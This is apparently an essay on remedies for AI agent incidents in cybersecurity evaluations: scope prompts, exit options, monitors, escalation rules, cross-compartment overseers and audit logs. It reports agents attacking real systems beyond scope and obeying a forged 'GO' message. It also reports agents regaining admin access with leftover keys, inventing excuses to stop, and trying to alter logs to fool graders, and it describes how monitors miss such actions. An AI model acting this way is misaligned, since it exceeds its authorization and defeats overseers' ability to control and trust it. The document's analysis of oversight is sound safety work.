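Telling an agent the limits of its task reveals much less than sharing a transcript. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes practices the company now asks of every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards. Each prompt should state the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries, and should phrase boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access").

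The claim becomes false if somebody misconfigures the network, and a model that then finds working connections may infer that the internet it has reached is fake. The instruction still applies however the network is set up.

Anthropic's replays of the incidents support the change but suggest that stating the limits once at the start is not enough. A reminder to Mythos 5 of its scope lost much of its effect after a single turn. Software that repeats the limits just before a risky action would probably work better than a longer opening prompt.

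Plain facts also left the agent's motive in place, because it still had a task that it could not finish. In one experiment, researchers showed the internal research model only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. This corrected its false belief, and it never attacked the real systems, but in every replay it began looking for simulated ones to attack instead.

An agent that acts on statements about its permissions can also act on forged ones. During the Hugging Face incident, according to OpenAI, one agent hesitated to run code on the company's systems because nobody had authorized it. Another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorization and continued. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorized instructions. A company can reduce the risk further by sending scope statements through a channel that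 only its operators can write to, like the separate channel for trusted instructions that Peters-Gill and colleagues added to CaMeL.

### A way to stop and say why

An agent with an impossible task has information that its overseers need, because they generally believe the task can be done. The evaluation that led to the Hugging Face incident included 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. These were 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so the agents looking for help elsewhere were mostly the ones that were stuck.

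OpenAI is making wider use of graders that reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Anthropic asks its testing partners to confirm before a run that each challenge has a solution, so the agent doesn't have to discover that a challenge is unsolvable.

The best evidence for offering an exit comes from a replay in which Anthropic's research model could end a broken task without penalty, and always did so soon after its target disappeared. When Anthropic restarted the run from a later point, where the model was already debating whether the internet was real, the model quit within ten turns in only 40% of replays. An agent seems less likely to take an exit once it has found a possible workaround.

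Agents may also stop when they shouldn't. Anthropic reviewed training episodes in which Mythos 5 had reasoned in a biased way, and in 18.6% of them the model had invented an excuse to give up. Such episodes were rare, since reviewers flagged only about 2% to 3% of training for any biased reasoning. But a company that rewards agents for stopping will probably see more of them unless someone checks the agents' reasons. An attacker could also make agents stop needlessly, for instance by sending emails that make every payment look suspicious.

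The payer would benefit from a milder option than quitting. Just as an air traffic controller can refuse an aircraft without leaving work, the payer could hold one payment and ask the reader whether anything about the email was unusual. The reader could choose its answer from a fixed list, so almost nothing an attacker wrote would reach the payer. Nobody has published a trial of this arrangement. An honest supplier would sometimes wait longer for its money, but that is usually a much smaller loss than 18,400 euros.

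### Facts for whoever decides

Some decisions depend on a fact that no score can replace, as in Chu and Shen's connector task and Heng's hidden-event test. Supplying the fact worked very well in both, but the tasks were artificial and the researchers knew which fact mattered.

Monitors can also lack such facts. Anthropic tested whether the classifier behind auto mode in Claude Code, its coding agent, would have stopped the incidents. This classifier reviews each action before it happens and can block it. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic suggests that the research model's run looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which the classifier had instructions not to block. Whether breaking into a computer was acceptable depended on whose computer it was, and none of the original prompts listed the permitted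 targets.

Anthropic now recommends giving the monitor the scope of each exercise, so that it can alert a person and end the run if the model goes outside that scope. This remedy is unusually easy to adopt because a list of permitted addresses is short and contains no customer data, and the agent already has it. Anthropic also reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behavior in these incidents, but it built them after studying that behavior. A fairer test would use incidents that the designers had never seen.

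Passing on facts is riskier when they come from outside sources. A reader that forwards a sentence from an email also forwards anything an attacker wrote in it, so for warning signs the designer has anticipated, a checkbox is safer than quoted text.

### Rules that carry warnings between teams

OpenAI's remedies also cover its staff, because one team had seen the message board weeks before the leaders of the July response needed to know about it. According to its technical report, OpenAI is adding a protocol for misaligned behavior to its incident response plan. The protocol will list behaviors that staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorized coordination between agents or runs. It will also name the teams that must take part and specify who may pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders or approve a restart.

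The list could make a difference if it includes unauthorized coordination, because staff in the position of the June responders would no longer have to find a message board alarming before passing the warning on.

Under another new rule, OpenAI pages staff at any hour about the most severe alerts and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. At NASA, by contrast, engineers had to prove that a flight was unsafe. OpenAI is also working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody answered the page.

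These rules still depend on human judgment. The June responders might have called their alert a false positive within 30 minutes, and a list written after one incident may omit the cause of the next one. OpenAI has not published a test of the new process. A company could run one by giving one team a harmless but realistic warning and measuring how long it takes to reach someone who can stop the work. More employees also learn about unfixed weaknesses when a warning is escalated, so the recipients need to be a known group.

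OpenAI estimates that monitoring on this scale adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, though the figure varies widely between workloads (Virtualization Review, *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach Adds New Safeguards*, 2026).

People may also dismiss the warnings that reach them. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was finding cheating and faulty setups in its training environments faster than its staff could fix them. It stopped all changes to these environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use. Human reviewers dismissed some of the automated flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training longer.

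### A reader across all compartments

All these remedies work best when somebody already knows which fact matters. An overseer that could read every compartment, but not send money or change files, might also find combinations nobody had anticipated. For example, it could compare the odd email with the payment that depended on it. Feynman was in a similar position at Oak Ridge, where he could look at both sides of the wall that had boxes stacked against it.

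No one has published a trial of such an overseer on joint facts. The closest is Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, which shows that a company can search across separate runs at that scale. But the search came months after the incidents, and Anthropic already knew what kind of event it was looking for.

OpenAI is building part of an overseer that works while agents are running. It plans to monitor all its research environments to a common standard, covering account permissions, network traffic and changes to the systems that manage its computers. This should reveal patterns across teams, but mostly in how agents use machines. It would be less likely to reveal that an email and an invoice are inconsistent.

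The main objection is that whoever can see everything becomes the most valuable target, which is a practical concern. On July 19, during the same series of evaluations, agents read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI, including credentials for the sensors of its cybersecurity monitoring tool. Nothing in OpenAI's timeline indicates that they used those credentials to interfere with monitoring, but in its report OpenAI advises companies to assume that models may attack the control systems.

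If the overseer is a language model that reads every document in the company, an attacker can reach it by hiding an instruction in any of them, without stealing its credentials. An honest mistake can also spread this way, as when Mythos 5's repeated statements that it was in a simulation persuaded Anthropic's monitor.

The overseer may also have too much to read. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that oversight can become saturated faster than people can intervene. They add that some oversight techniques rely on properties of current models that may not last. Reading a model's reasoning, for example, works only while the reasoning is legible and reasonably honest.

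### Making the overseer a safer target

One proposal is to put a person in the role. A person doesn't follow instructions hidden in white text on a web page, and can notice something odd without a rule for it. But people are slow and tire of false alarms.

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data and Society, argue that putting a human in the loop achieves little by itself. They studied how researchers in a computational biology laboratory evaluated AI agents, and concluded that an effective overseer must know what the system can and cannot do, observe what it is doing, have real control over it, and be able to intervene in time. Being able to pause a system is of little use to an overseer who can't tell when to do so. Without these conditions, the overseer's main role is to take the blame when something goes wrong.

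They also note that reliable agents can be harder to supervise than unreliable ones, because people stop expecting failures. Their recommendations include giving overseers enough time, training and authority, and having several levels of oversight that follow the work through an organization. These recommendations are sensible, but the evidence comes from observing a laboratory, and they did not test whether better-supported overseers catch more failures. If the payment firm followed them, one employee wouldn't have to read every email and payment. Software could pick out a few cases a day, leaving the employee enough time to phone the suppliers.

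The software could be much simpler than a language model. For example, a fixed rule could hold any payment to a new account if the request came by email, and no argument in the email would change the result. Consilience offers some support for this approach. Its controller applied fixed thresholds to six numbers, without seeing anyone's private facts, and did slightly better on HiddenBench than a language model in the same role. However, those numbers came partly from a language model that judged whether each message added new evidence, so a misleading message could still influence the controller. A simple program also finds only the combinations that somebody has specified, so it would miss the others, which the overseer was meant to find.

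If the overseer can put a payment on hold but cannot make one, an attacker who controls it cannot use it to steal money. The attacker could still use its alerts to leak what it has read, so the alerts should contain only references, such as the numbers of a payment and an email. A person with permission to read both would then look them up and compare them.

A compromised overseer could also do nothing, which would be hard to distinguish from having nothing to report. Planted test cases would help reveal this. OpenAI is adding decoys and automated probes to check that its controls still work. A company could similarly test whether an overseer combines information across compartments by planting evidence of a fake fraud, half in one compartment and half in another.

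Logging every record that the overseer opens makes misuse easier to detect, provided that the overseer can't edit the log. There is some evidence that logs can be protected in this way. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their own outputs and message logs to fool automated graders, but none of the attempts it observed changed the records that the graders and monitors received.

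These measures make the overseer a less attractive target but don't remove the danger, so it makes sense to limit how much the overseer reads. The payment firm needs someone to compare its inbox with its payments, but that reader doesn't also need to see the firm's medical claims and source code.

### Logs that hold what the compartments protect

A log can reveal a joint fact only if it contains both halves. If the payment firm logs only that the reader filled in four fields, an investigator will not learn that the email was strange. But logging the whole email creates another copy of information the firm had kept from most of its agents and staff.

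*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 30 experts in Valencia in March 2026, describes a paradox of traceability. For example, an agent that could make a catastrophic medical error needs an audit trail, but the trail may contain intimate details about patients. People with access to records collected for safety can also use them for other purposes.

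The workshop suggested several directions for research but did not test them. They include layered audit trails, role-based access, disclosure of only the relevant parts of a record, cryptographic checks that reveal tampering, and different storage periods for routine data and evidence. For the payment firm, a top layer might record that an account number had changed and which email it came from, while the email itself stayed in a lower layer that few people could open.

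This would work well after a theft, when an investigator knows which payment to examine. It would help less in preventing one, because somebody has to suspect a connection before asking for the lower layer. The 9/11 Commission made the same objection to need-to-know rules. Putting more warning signs in the top layer, such as a mark for any email that discourages a phone call, would partly solve this, but each extra sign reveals a little more about the message.

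Keeping logs longer helps investigators but can also help intruders. Anthropic discovered its January incident only in August, so a rule that deleted transcripts after six months could have erased the evidence. On July 19, agents using a different OpenAI model found signing-key material and code that earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used them to regain administrator access. Those files were not an audit log, but a log that contained passwords or keys would pose the same risk.

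### Barriers between organizations

A company can impose any of these remedies on its own agents, but a joint fact can also be split between companies. If the supplier had recorded its office closure only in its own calendar, no overseer inside the payment firm could have found it.

Reid and colleagues divide systems of agents into three tiers according to who can set the rules. Under singular governance, one organization controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organizations share an environment with agreed rules, and none can change the whole system alone. In open environments, such as the public internet, there is no central authority. Reid and colleagues intend the framework to show who can act on each risk and where nobody can. They leave open what governments should do about the gaps.

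Under this classification, an overseer across all compartments mainly helps with the first tier. The tests that Irregular ran for several competing developers were closer to the second tier, which depends on agreements like Anthropic's new requirements for testing partners. Those requirements say that the partner's monitor must alert a person when a model leaves its scope, but Anthropic cannot require a partner to tell it what happened to Google's models.

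Passi and Singh recommend that organizations using agents secure audit rights, including independent review and access to incident records. METR's agreement with Anthropic gives an outsider this kind of access, for a limited time and after the harm was done. A contract could arrange it beforehand, requiring a contractor that sees the same fault in two customers' tests to warn all its customers. The contractor would need to disclose only that a supposedly offline environment had reached the internet, which would reveal very little about either customer's models.
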